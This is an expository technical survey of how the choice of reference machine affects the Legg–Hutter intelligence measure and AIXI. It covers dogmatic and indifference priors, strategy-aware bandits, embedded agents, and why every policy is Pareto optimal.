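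The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield theorem, from the 1950s, covers all rules of this kind. Royer explains it by comparing glass-box procedures, which can read a program's text, with black-box procedures, which can only choose inputs and see the outputs. The theorem concerns programs that halt on every input. If a glass-box procedure always gives an answer for such programs, and gives the same answer for any two with the same behaviour, then some black-box procedure gives the same answers.

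When histories and actions are encoded as numbers, each output of a computable extended environment meets both conditions. A black-box procedure must answer after a finite number of queries. So for every computable agent and every history, finitely many of the agent's hypothetical responses determine the output, and any other computable agent with the same responses gets the same output. The theorem sets no common limit on how many responses this takes.

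A single output therefore cannot pick out exactly one policy, because other policies give the same responses on any finite list of histories, but a further derivation shows that the total reward can. An environment can store a target $\pi$ and, in each cycle, compare the player with it on one more history from the numbered list. It gives a reward of 1 when it finds the first disagreement, and 0 in every other cycle. The target gets a total of 0, and every other computable policy gets 1. Even agents that are traditionally equivalent to the target escape the punishment, whereas in $\nu_\pi$ they would share it. The environment's complexity is at most $K(\pi)$ plus a constant.

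This construction relies on $\Upsilon_{ext}$ having no discount. With a discount, an agent that first disagrees with the target late in the list would get almost as little as the target.

Program text would matter more under a weaker definition. In *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) consider procedures that must confirm when a function has some property but may run forever when it does not. A program can be more useful to these procedures than the function's outputs alone. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, in a broad class of cases, the only additional information the procedures can use is an upper bound on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which the program's length provides.

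For example, consider agents that go left for the first $n$ histories on the list and right for all later ones. Call $n$ special if its shortest description is much shorter than its own digits, as is true of a trillion but not of a typical thirteen-digit number. Take the group of agents that either switch to right at a special number or always go left. Someone who sees only an always-left agent's behaviour can never confirm that it belongs to this group, because it might still switch at a number that is not special. Someone who has a short program for the agent can confirm it after seeing enough left moves, because the program would then provide a short description of any number at which the agent could still switch, making that number special.

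An environment could give a single reward of 1 after confirming that the agent belongs to this group. The total reward would depend only on the policy, but the cycle in which it arrived would depend on the program's length. Alexander and colleagues' definition rules this out because it requires the same output in every cycle for all programs that implement a policy, not just the same total.

Some environments in their library need only black-box access. One of these rewards an agent for ignoring rewards. It creates an untrained copy of the agent, trains it as if every reward had been 0, and compares its action with the agent's. The learning-rate example needs more than black-box access because it changes a setting inside the copy. The theorem implies that environments that meet the definition can compute just as much with black-box access as they can by reading the agent's code, but it does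 not cover speed. Royer shows that if P = NP, reading a program's text would give more power to procedures limited to polynomial time, a standard criterion of efficiency. P = NP is the unproved claim that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can be solved quickly. Running time does not affect $\Upsilon_{ext}$.

### Environments that react to a private strategy

An environment may also have partial knowledge of the agent and use it to help the agent. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) studies environments that react to an agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. The simplest example is a slot machine with two arms, called a two-armed bandit. In each round, the bandit secretly places a reward behind one arm, and the agent gets the reward if it pulls that arm.

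The bandit starts from baseline probabilities $Q(z)$ of 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, and then shifts them in response to the agent's strategy:

$$P(z)=\frac{Q(z)\,e^{\beta U(z)}}{\sum_{z'}Q(z')\,e^{\beta U(z')}} .$$

Here $U(z)$ is the agent's expected payoff if the reward is behind arm $z$. A positive $\beta$ makes the bandit friendly and a negative one makes it adversarial. The size of $\beta$ determines how far the bandit moves from its baseline. For example, if the agent always pulls arm 1 and $\beta=-2$, the bandit reduces the probability of placing the reward there from 0.4 to about 0.08.

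Ortega and Legg compare two ways of playing 1,000 rounds. One agent tosses a fair coin each time, and the other pulls arm 1 in 500 rounds and then arm 2 in 500 rounds. Both pull each arm about equally often. The formula gives these expected rewards per round:

| Bandit | $\beta$ | Coin tosses | Fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
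| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Against the coin-tosser, $U$ is 0.5 for both arms, so the bandit keeps its baseline for every $\beta$. A predictable agent gains from a friendly bandit and loses to an adversarial one. When $\beta$ is very negative, the bandit almost always places the reward behind the arm the agent is less likely to pull. It then works like the environment that rewards the least likely action of a random policy, except that it stores no description of a particular agent. In the limit as $\beta \to -\infty$, every deterministic agent earns 0 and the coin-tosser still earns 0.5.

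Ortega and Legg also calculate the best strategy for a four-armed bandit in which arms with higher average payoffs have lower variance. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the agent should mostly pull the arm with the highest average. It should mix its choices when $\beta$ is negative and stick to one arm when $\beta$ is positive. As $\beta$ grows, the best arm shifts to one with a lower average and higher variance, because a friendly bandit can raise the payoff of a more variable arm with a smaller departure from its baseline. An agent that mistakes a friendly environment for an indifferent one can therefore choose the wrong arm.

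These bandits use less information about the agent than extended environments can. They react to the agent's action probabilities in the current round, never to what it would do in a history it cannot reach. They would therefore treat two traditionally equivalent agents the same way, unlike the environment of Proposition 6.

Ortega and Legg suggest a test for whether an environment reacts to an agent's strategy. If the environment responds only to actions, then once the action is known, knowing the strategy doesn't help predict the response. The mutual information $I(\pi;z\,|\,x)$ is then zero, where $\pi$ is the strategy, $x$ is the action and $z$ is the response. If it is positive, the environment must have some access to the strategy.

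The test requires data from several strategies, because the mutual information is always zero when the strategy never changes. Suppose an agent always pulls arm 1 and finds the reward there in 8 per cent of rounds. The bandit could be very adversarial, or it could be indifferent with a baseline of 0.08 for that arm.

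## How far can the choice of reference machine change an agent's score?

In the earlier example with three environments, agent A scored 0.5 and agent B scored 0.375. A succeeded only in the first environment, which had a weight of 1/2. Suppose another reference machine has a one-bit program for the third environment and a three-bit program for the first, which swaps their weights of 1/2 and 1/8. A now scores 0.125 and B scores 0.75. Both agents act as before, and no program length has changed by more than two bits.

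Leike and Hutter found a general method for such reversals. It uses only ordinary environments and can move an agent's score from near the top of the scale to near the bottom.

### Giving one environment almost all the weight

The method starts from a lemma about mixtures. Let $\xi$ be a universal mixture with weights $w_\nu$, let $\rho$ be any environment in the class, and let $q$ and $q'$ be fractions with $q>0$, $q'\ge 0$ and $q+q'\le 1$. Then

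$$\xi' \;=\; q\,\xi + q'\rho$$

is a universal mixture too. To see why, look at the weights. In $\xi'$ every environment keeps $q$ times its old weight, and $\rho$ gets an extra $q'$. All the weights are still positive, because $q$ and the old weights are. They add up to at most $q+q'$, which is at most 1. Leike and Hutter also want a program to be able to approximate the weights from below, and a program that does this for the old weights can easily do it for the new ones.

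$q$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. With $q=0.001$ and $q'=0.999$, one environment chosen by the designer has 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the others share the rest in their old proportions.

A reference machine can give one environment a total weight close to 1, even though each program has at least one bit and so adds at most $2^{-1}$. The same environment can appear in the list of programs many times, because programs that differ only in useless steps behave identically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses this fact in a lemma about choosing the machine. The machine first reads a run of ones that ends with a zero, and the length of this code selects an entry from the list. If the first eight entries are copies of the chosen environment, their codes are 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to eight bits, and their weights add up to at least 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/256, or about 0.996.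 Every other program comes later in the list, so the machine can still run all of them.

Leike and Hutter turn the mixing lemma against AIXI in their Corollary 14. Take the AIXI for some mixture $\xi$ and call its first action $a_1$. Let $\nu$ be the environment that sends agents to hell if they start with $a_1$ and to heaven otherwise. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the new mixture is $\xi'=0.99\,\nu+0.01\,\xi$, and the scores are

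$$\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\text{AIXI}) \;=\; 0.99\cdot 0 + 0.01\,V_\xi^{\text{AIXI}} \;\le\; 0.01,$$

$$\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi) \;=\; 0.99\cdot 1 + 0.01\,V_\xi^{\pi} \;\ge\; 0.99 \quad\text{for any } \pi \text{ with another first action.}$$

An agent that takes a different first action from AIXI scores at least 0.98 higher, whatever it does afterward. The proof depends only on AIXI's first action, so it applies to any other deterministic agent.

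The AIXI policy for the new mixture $\xi'$ is different: it avoids $a_1$ and gets the highest possible score on $\xi'$. AIXI is therefore sure to have the highest score, a property called balanced Pareto optimality, only if the agent and the test use the same mixture.

Legg and Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score high on any reference machine, provided they can first train on samples. Such training could help AIXI avoid the failure in Corollary 14. If each sample starts afresh, AIXI would soon learn that $a_1$ earns nothing and try something else. Legg and Veness think the choice of machine matters more for limited agents and can significantly change the results of a practical test.

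A heavily weighted environment can also leave a gap in the range of scores. In their Remark 12, Leike and Hutter give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell. The score then depends almost entirely on the first action, and a deterministic agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Random agents, which the remark does not cover, can score in between. An agent that chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin scores about 0.5.

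### A prior that makes AIXI follow any policy

Corollary 14 changes the test but not AIXI. Leike and Hutter can also change AIXI's behaviour by changing its prior. They call the changed prior the dogmatic prior, because the threat of hell makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy $\pi$ as if it were an ideology.

The construction adds one environment $\nu$ to a universal mixture $\xi$. As long as the agent takes the actions that $\pi$ would take, $\nu$ returns observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$. At the first departure, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0, and it does so in every later cycle too. The policy must be computable, because $\nu$ has to work out what $\pi$ would do. By the mixing lemma,

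$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

is a universal mixture. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.05, so the odds are ten to one in favour of $\nu$.

Suppose AIXI has followed $\pi$ and has seen some history $h$. Bayes' rule multiplies each part's weight by the probability that part gave to $h$. These probabilities are equal because $\nu$ copies $\xi$ for an obedient agent. The odds therefore stay at ten to one in favor of $\nu$ however long AIXI obeys, so it assigns probability 10/11 to $\nu$ and 1/11 to $\xi$.

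At this point AIXI compares its two options. If it keeps following $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same future, so it can expect at least $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, the value of $\pi$ from here on. If it departs, it expects 0 with probability 10/11 and at most 1 with probability 1/11. In general,

$$\text{obeying} \;\ge\; V_\xi^\pi(h), \qquad \text{departing} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon .$$

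For $\varepsilon=0.1$, departing from $\pi$ is worth at most about 0.091, so AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever the value of $\pi$ is above 0.1. It departs only when that value is at most 0.1, so it gives up little by doing so.

A two-armed bandit shows how much reward AIXI can lose this way. Suppose the first arm pays 0.3 on average, the second pays 0.9, and $\pi$ always pulls the first. After long play, AIXI expects about 0.3 from staying with the first arm. Even if $\xi$ alone predicted 0.9 for the second arm, AIXI would value switching at only 0.9/11, or about 0.08. So it never switches, even though a single positive reward from the second arm would rule out $\nu$.

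AIXI still predicts well what it actually sees. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value while it follows that policy. The theorem does not cover actions that AIXI never takes, and the false belief in AIXI's prior concerns only those actions.

The added environment has to copy $\xi$ for this to work. In *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter considers a simpler hell that gives a small fixed reward for obeying. AIXI would quickly learn that it was not in this hell, because the rewards it received for obeying would differ from that fixed amount. The commenter therefore proposes a hell that returns the same distribution of rewards and inputs as the standard prior for as long as the agent obeys.

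### A dogmatic AIXI can fail at prediction

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. Its average reward is 1/3, well above a threshold of 0.1. With the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI follows $\pi$ and also gets only a third of the bits right, while guessing by coin toss would get half right on average.

The guarantee for universal predictors does not prevent this. It limits the mistakes of a predictor that always picks the more likely bit, but AIXI picks the guess with the higher expected total reward. AIXI's prior includes an environment in which departing from $\pi$ ends all future reward, so it may guess the bit it considers less likely.

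AIXI does succeed at this task if it maximizes only the next reward. Leike and Hutter's explanation is that the agent is so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it. The threshold in the dogmatic prior explains the result in more detail. Over many cycles $\pi$ is worth about 1/3, but in two cycles out of three its next guess earns nothing. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead learns to expect almost nothing from $\pi$ in those cycles, so it can depart from $\pi$ without losing much. If it then gets a reward, that rules out $\nu$.

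Leike and Hutter extend the result to other tasks and other Bayesian agents. If the prior can give environments arbitrary weights, a dogmatic prior can keep an agent in any loop of states with a positive expected reward. A notable exception is ergodic Markov decision processes, where an agent can always get back to any state, so no hell is permanent. If the agent's effective planning horizon also grows without limit, its shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero.

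### How high or low can a policy score?

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow $\pi$ only while $\pi$'s prospects stay above the threshold. Leike and Hutter use the discount to draw conclusions about total value. With $\gamma_t=0.95^t$, rewards after cycle 90 carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Two agents that act alike for 90 cycles therefore differ in value by less than 0.01 in any environment.

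There are finitely many histories of up to 90 cycles. After each of them, $\pi$ has positive expected value under $\xi$, because the mixture always includes environments that fit the history and then give reward. One can therefore choose a threshold below the smallest of these values, and AIXI will then follow $\pi$ for at least 90 cycles. The same argument works for any margin, so for every computable policy, some universal mixture makes AIXI's value match the policy's to within that margin in every environment at once, even incomputable ones (Corollary 8).

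The match is exact if the agent has a finite lifetime, meaning that rewards after some cycle $m$ do not count. Then $\pi$ need not be computable, because a program can store every action that $\pi$ might take in the first $m$ cycles. Every policy therefore behaves exactly like the AIXI of some universal mixture throughout the agent's lifetime (Corollary 9).

By Theorem 11, computable policies can score arbitrarily close to any policy, computable or not. This is also because a program can store actions in a table. A program that stores AIXI's responses for the first 90 cycles gets within 0.01 of AIXI's score. If each cycle has two possible percepts, the table needs about $10^{27}$ entries. Nobody can compute the right entries in general, but some finite table contains them. AIXI itself is not computable, and no computable policy gets exactly the highest score.

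An agent that minimises expected reward under $\xi$ gets the lowest possible score. This agent is just as hard to build as AIXI, because replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns one task into the other. Its score is above 0, since the class includes an environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. By Theorem 11, computable policies also come arbitrarily close to this lowest score.

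Corollary 13 combines these results to construct an AIXI that does badly on a fixed test. Suppose the test uses the mixture $\xi$. Some computable policy scores within 0.005 of the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI match that policy's score to within 0.005. The resulting AIXI comes within 0.01 of the lowest possible score on the test, although it has the highest possible score on its own mixture.

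The same tools also show that for every computable policy $\pi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ on which $\pi$ scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum (Corollary 15). The AIXI for $\xi'$ has the maximum score on $\xi'$ by definition. By Corollary 8, $\pi$ scores almost as much as this AIXI in every environment, including $\xi'$ itself. In Leike and Hutter's example, the nearly optimal policy is to do nothing.

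Under the dogmatic prior, a policy has to act like $\pi$ in every cycle to keep earning reward, because $\nu$ stops all reward once the policy departs from $\pi$. A simpler way to give $\pi$ a high score is to put 99 per cent of the weight on an environment that rewards its first action, but every other policy with the same first action would then get a high score too.

### A prior that makes all policies equal

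With a finite lifetime $m$, a reference machine can also give every policy exactly the same score. Leike and Hutter call this the indifference prior. Suppose there are two actions, left and right. The machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key and runs the rest of the program on a normal machine. In every cycle where the key has a 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

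For $m=2$, the four keys are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent goes left twice, the keys turn its actions into left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right. If it goes right and then left, the keys produce the same four sequences in a different order. All four keys have the same weight, so the agent's choices do not affect the probabilities of what it sees. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

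This machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural. It also works only for a lifetime fixed in advance, because an agent that cared about one more cycle would have an action that no key could change. In prediction, the limit of $K(x)$ mistakes has a similar weakness. If every program is longer than $m$ bits, a predictor can be wrong in each of the first $m$ cycles without exceeding the limit.

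### What does the invariance theorem still guarantee?

The invariance theorem does give some protection to scores, and its size is easy to derive. If complexities on two reference machines differ by at most $c$ bits, each weight changes by a factor of at most $2^c$. Values are never negative, so the weighted sums obey the same limits:

$$2^{-c}\,\Upsilon(\pi)\;\le\;\Upsilon'(\pi)\;\le\;2^{c}\,\Upsilon(\pi).$$

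In the three-environment example $c$ was 2. A's score fell by a factor of 4, the largest change possible, and B's doubled.

To be sure that A stays ahead of B on the other machine, one has to allow for the worst case, in which A's score shrinks by $2^c$ and B's grows by $2^c$. This requires

$$\Upsilon(A)\;>\;4^{c}\,\Upsilon(B).$$

For $c=10$ the factor is 1,048,576. Scores cannot exceed 1, so B would have to score less than about one millionth. But every agent gets full reward in the environment whose reward is always 1. If that environment has a program of 20 bits or fewer, it adds at least $2^{-20}$, or 1/1,048,576, to every agent's score, so no pair of agents can meet the condition.

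Leaving out environments in which the two agents do equally well improves the condition. Let $P$ be the weighted sum of A's leads in the environments where A does better, and $N$ the weighted sum of B's leads where B does better. The ranking is safe if $P>4^cN$. This helps little if the agents open with different actions, because $N$ then includes the environment that punishes A's opening, where B leads by a full point. If this environment has a program of at most 20 bits, $N$ is at least $2^{-20}$, and with a ten-bit interpreter ($c=10$) $P$ would have to be greater than 1. Most interpreters need far more than ten bits, which makes either condition even harder to meet.

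### How different is a damaging machine from a normal one?

One might hope that only very strange machines cause trouble. Leike and Hutter measure this with compilers, programs that let one machine run another machine's programs. They give upper limits on the number of extra bits this takes, where $U$ is a normal machine and $U'$ is the damaging one:

| Prior | Extra bits to run $U'$ on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on $U'$ |
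|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+O(1)$ | $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ |
| Indifference | $K(U)+K(m)+O(1)$ | $m$ |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself, and $O(1)$ stands for a fixed number of bits.

For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to run any normal program, and for a threshold of one in a billion it needs only 30. It can therefore describe all the usual environments almost as briefly as a normal machine can, and for $\varepsilon=0.1$ no agent's score falls by more than a factor of 16. The machine distorts scores by giving one environment a very short new program, which can enormously increase that environment's weight.

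In the other direction, the compiler can be much longer because it includes a description of $\pi$. If $\pi$ is simple, such as "do nothing", that description is short and most of the compiler's length comes from describing $U$. The constant $c$ in the invariance theorem must cover both directions, so it is at least as large as the length of the longer of the two shortest compilers.

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a third example, the Gödel prior, whose machine can run $U$'s programs with no extra bits. The thesis classes all three machines as unnatural. A short compiler for normal programs is therefore not enough to show that a machine is harmless. One could require short compilers in both directions, but their length would be relative to some machine, which someone would also have to choose.

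### Agents that predict one another

In the results so far, AIXI is separate from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies embedded agents, which model themselves as part of the world they predict. Each agent uses a mixture over whole universes. Each universe generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and may contain other agents that predict this agent in return. With a suitable oracle, the mixture includes the true universe, so the agent's predictions of what actually happens converge to the true probabilities on any reference machine.

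The agent's behaviour can still depend on the machine. Theorem 5.33 concerns agents that plan a fixed number of steps $k$ ahead and expect their later actions to follow their mixture's predictions. For every $k$, there is a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs.

A made-up example with $k=1$ shows how this can happen. Going up always gives a reward of 0.5. Going down gives 0 on the first step of an unbroken run and 1 on each later step. With a discount of $0.9^t$, going down forever is worth 0.9 and going up forever is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent predicts that, whatever it does now, it will go up from the next step on. Going down is then worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so the agent goes up. It makes the same calculation at every later step and never gets the larger reward.

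The hard part of the proof is making the agent keep such a belief about itself. The machine gives its shortest codes to copies of a universe in which the agent always goes up, as in the example with eight copies. But going down once would rule out these copies, and the other programs in the mixture would then determine the agent's predictions. The machine therefore also contains modified versions of those programs, in which the agent goes up forever after $k$ consecutive steps down. With eight copies at the front of the list, each modified version has a code at least seven bits shorter than its original, and so at least 128 times the weight. The agent expects to return to "up" even after $k$ steps down, although it has never tested this by going down.

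In this proof, the harmful belief is about the agent's own later choices, whereas the dogmatic prior gave AIXI a false belief about how the environment would respond. The theorem holds with or without an oracle, and also for agents that are separate from their environment, such as Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead and predicts its own later actions. Catt and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that such failures would occur only in exotic hypothesis classes, but the counterexample uses a standard class, and only its reference machine is unusual. The theorem does not show that the failure occurs on a machine that people would naturally choose.

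Agents can avoid this particular failure by planning ever further ahead. Theorem 5.32 shows that a group of agents approaches a subjective equilibrium on every reference machine if their planning depth grows without limit and their calculation errors shrink to zero. In this equilibrium, each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. This can leave room for many different policies. Proposition 4.29 shows that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some beliefs make exactly that policy the best response.

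Embedded agents may be even more prone to dogmatic beliefs than AIXI, because they can treat their own actions as evidence. Such an agent may believe that departing from its policy would be strong evidence that its universe has low rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests more active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. Exploration can expose a false belief, but it can also lead the agent to try something that permanently disables it.

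One feature of the embedded prior survives every change of machine. Theorem 5.36 shows that the prior always links policies with environments, so that learning about one changes the probabilities of the other. The strength of the link between a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ is roughly

$$K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the universe in which the two interact. If both use the same subroutine of a million bits, a program for $\lambda$ has to contain it only once, so the link is about a million bits strong. Another reference machine changes each of the three terms by at most $c$ bits. It cannot remove all strong links, because shared subroutines can be arbitrarily long.

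This has a consequence for punishing environments, though it is not part of the theorem. The environment $\nu_\pi$ contains a copy of $\pi$. If both include a little random noise, so that every action and percept is possible, the universe containing them takes about $K(\pi)$ bits to describe, rather than $2K(\pi)$. A complex agent is therefore far more likely to face its own punishing environment under an embedded prior than under independent weights. The same is true of an environment that simulates $\pi$ to reward it.

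## Why is every policy Pareto optimal?

Every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that never does anything, so Pareto optimality cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. This standard is appealing because it uses no weights, whereas the highest Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference machine. A new reference machine changes the weights of the environments but not how well a policy does in them, so it cannot change which policies are Pareto optimal.

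### Hutter's result for AIXI

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Suppose some policy $p$ dominated it. Every weight is positive, so

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{p} \;>\; \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^{\text{AIXI}} .$$

But these sums are the two policies' scores, and AIXI has the highest score by definition, so no such $p$ exists.

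Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and he proved that AIXI satisfies a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality. A rival policy can beat AIXI in some environments, but its weighted gains there never exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. Suppose a rival loses 0.1 in an environment of weight 1/8 and gains in only one other. Its gain can be at most 0.025 if that other environment has weight 1/2, or 0.4 if it has weight 1/32. The weights depend on the reference machine, so changing the machine changes both these limits and the policy that meets them.

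Hutter's proof of plain Pareto optimality works for any positive weights, which allows a shortcut derived here. With a finite lifetime, every policy behaves like the AIXI of some universal mixture. Applying the proof to that mixture shows that the policy is Pareto optimal, and this conclusion does not depend on the weights. With an infinite lifetime, the match is only approximate, so the general case needs another proof.

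### The proof of Theorem 18

Leike and Hutter prove the general case in their Theorem 18. Suppose another policy $\sigma$ dominates a deterministic policy $\pi$. Then $\sigma$ earns more than $\pi$ in some environment $\rho$, so both must reach a history $h'$ in $\rho$ after which they first act differently, while later rewards still count. Otherwise they would earn the same.

Suppose the actions differ in cycle $k$. The buddy environment $\mu$ replays the observations and rewards of $h'$ in the first $k-1$ cycles, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action in cycle $k$ is $\pi(h')$, every reward from then on is 1; otherwise, every reward is 0.

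Both policies take the same actions during the replay, because they see the same percepts as in $h'$, and they collect the same rewards. Then $\pi$ goes to heaven and $\sigma$ goes to hell. With $\Gamma_k$ for the sum of the discount factors from cycle $k$ on, the difference in value is

$$V_\mu^\pi - V_\mu^\sigma \;=\; \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma} \;>\; 0 .$$

So $\sigma$ does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$ and does not dominate it after all.

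Like the first-action environments, $\mu$ is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program stores only a finite list of percepts and one action. The weight of $\mu$ and the difference in value can both be tiny. With the discount $0.95^t$, a difference that starts in cycle 100 amounts to only about 0.006, but any positive amount is enough to prevent domination.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to policies that act at random. The environment then rewards an action that $\pi$ is more likely than $\sigma$ to take.

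It follows that no policy dominates any other. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't rank policies at all in this class.

### How buddies protect a policy that does nothing

Suppose an agent can either wait or press a button. In the lamp environment, a lamp lights up at the end of cycle 3 and stays on, and from cycle 4 each press gives a reward of 1. Waiting never gives a reward. The policy "do nothing" always waits, "always press" presses in every cycle, and "press when lit" waits until it sees that the lamp is on, then presses.

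One buddy of "do nothing" checks the first action. Another gives reward 0 for three cycles, showing a dark lamp in the first two and a lit one in the third, and then checks the fourth action. In both, waiting at the check leads to heaven and pressing leads to hell. The values below use the discount $0.95^t$.

| Environment | Do nothing | Always press | Press when lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
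| Buddy that checks the first action | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Buddy that checks the fourth action | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |

"Do nothing" scores higher than "always press" in the buddy that checks the first action, but not higher than "press when lit", which also waits at first. It scores higher than "press when lit" in the buddy that checks the fourth action. Proving a policy Pareto optimal takes many buddies because rival policies can depart from it after different histories.

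In these three environments, "press when lit" dominates "always press". But "always press" also has buddies, and one of them rewards pressing in the first cycle.

### Which classes of environments block the proof?

Every policy is Pareto optimal even in the class of finite-state partially observable Markov decision processes, which is much smaller than the class of all computable environments. In these processes, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, but the agent does not see the state directly. Leike and Hutter note that the buddies in their proof belong to this class. For example, the buddy that checks the fourth action has only six states: one for each of the first four cycles, plus heaven and hell.

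Excluding irreversible mistakes does not restore the criterion, as a small change to the construction shows. Suppose the buddy gives a reward of 1 for $\pi(h')$ in cycle $k$ only, and 0 to every agent in all later cycles. After cycle $k$ all agents have the same prospects, so the mistake has no lasting effect. But $\pi$ still leads by $\gamma_k/\Gamma$, which is positive if the discount gives cycle $k$ any weight.

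To block the proof, a class must also exclude environments that can single out one history and treat the next action differently. Two-armed bandits with fixed odds do this. Suppose arm 1 pays 1 with probability $p_1$ and arm 2 with probability $p_2$, and otherwise they pay 0. Two policies each try both arms once. One then stays with the arm that did better and the other with the arm that did worse. After a tie, both choose arm 1. The first policy's expected lead in each later cycle is

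$$p_1(1-p_2)(p_1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2(p_2-p_1) \;=\; (p_1-p_2)^2 .$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the arms differ. With odds of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, the lead is 0.36 per cycle. The policy that stays with the worse-looking arm is therefore not Pareto optimal in this class. (This example and the modified buddy are derivations made here.)

### Bayes-optimal agents when mistakes are reversible

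Bandits belong to the ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is permanent. For a lifetime of $m$ cycles, Hutter's simple method is to act at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of them, estimate how the states change, and then follow the best policy for that estimate. With a million cycles, the random phase takes 10,000, or 1 per cent. The average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to $m^{-1/3}$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. Hutter calls policies with this property self-optimizing.

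He also proves that if any policies are self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policies for a mixture over that class are too. If some policy comes within $\Delta$ of the best value in every environment of the class, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within $\Delta/w_\mu$ of the best value in the true environment $\mu$. A weight $w_\mu$ of 1/1,000 makes this bound a thousand times looser, but the average shortfall still approaches zero, so a bad prior can delay success in such a class but not prevent it.

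With discounted rewards, the planning horizon must also grow without limit. It does under the discount $1/t^2$ but not under $0.95^t$. Under $0.95^t$, rewards 200 cycles away count for about 0.00004 times as much as immediate ones, so a state that takes 200 cycles to leave is almost as bad as hell. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a dogmatic prior can then trap a Bayes-optimal agent even in ergodic environments.

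The class of all computable environments has no self-optimizing policy, because no policy does well in both the first-action environment for "left" and the one for "right".

### Optimality in the long run

Asymptotic optimality avoids this problem because the shortfall counts only reward that is still available. In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed it with several other notions of optimality and concluded that, of these, only its weak form was neither trivial nor dependent on the machine. The table includes later results.

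| Notion | Requirement | Status for all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | Highest value there | Requires knowing the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy dominates | Every policy has it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | Highest Legg–Hutter score | Depends on the reference machine |
| Self-optimizing | Average reward approaches the best possible | Impossible |
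| Strong asymptotic optimality | Shortfall approaches zero | Impossible for deterministic policies, possible for some random ones |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Average shortfall approaches zero | Possible, but AIXI fails |

AIXI fails even with a well-chosen machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in this class, whatever its prior. Orseau calls the cause the "good enough effect": at some point the agent expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain, so it stops exploring and never finds out if the environment changes afterwards.

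Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions and the discount $0.9^t$. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening. Trying the other action once at the start, then playing safe if it fails, is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But after a failed attempt in cycle 100, the agent's probability that the action will ever give a reward is 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. If the action starts to give a reward in cycle 1,000, the agent gets only half the available reward from then on.

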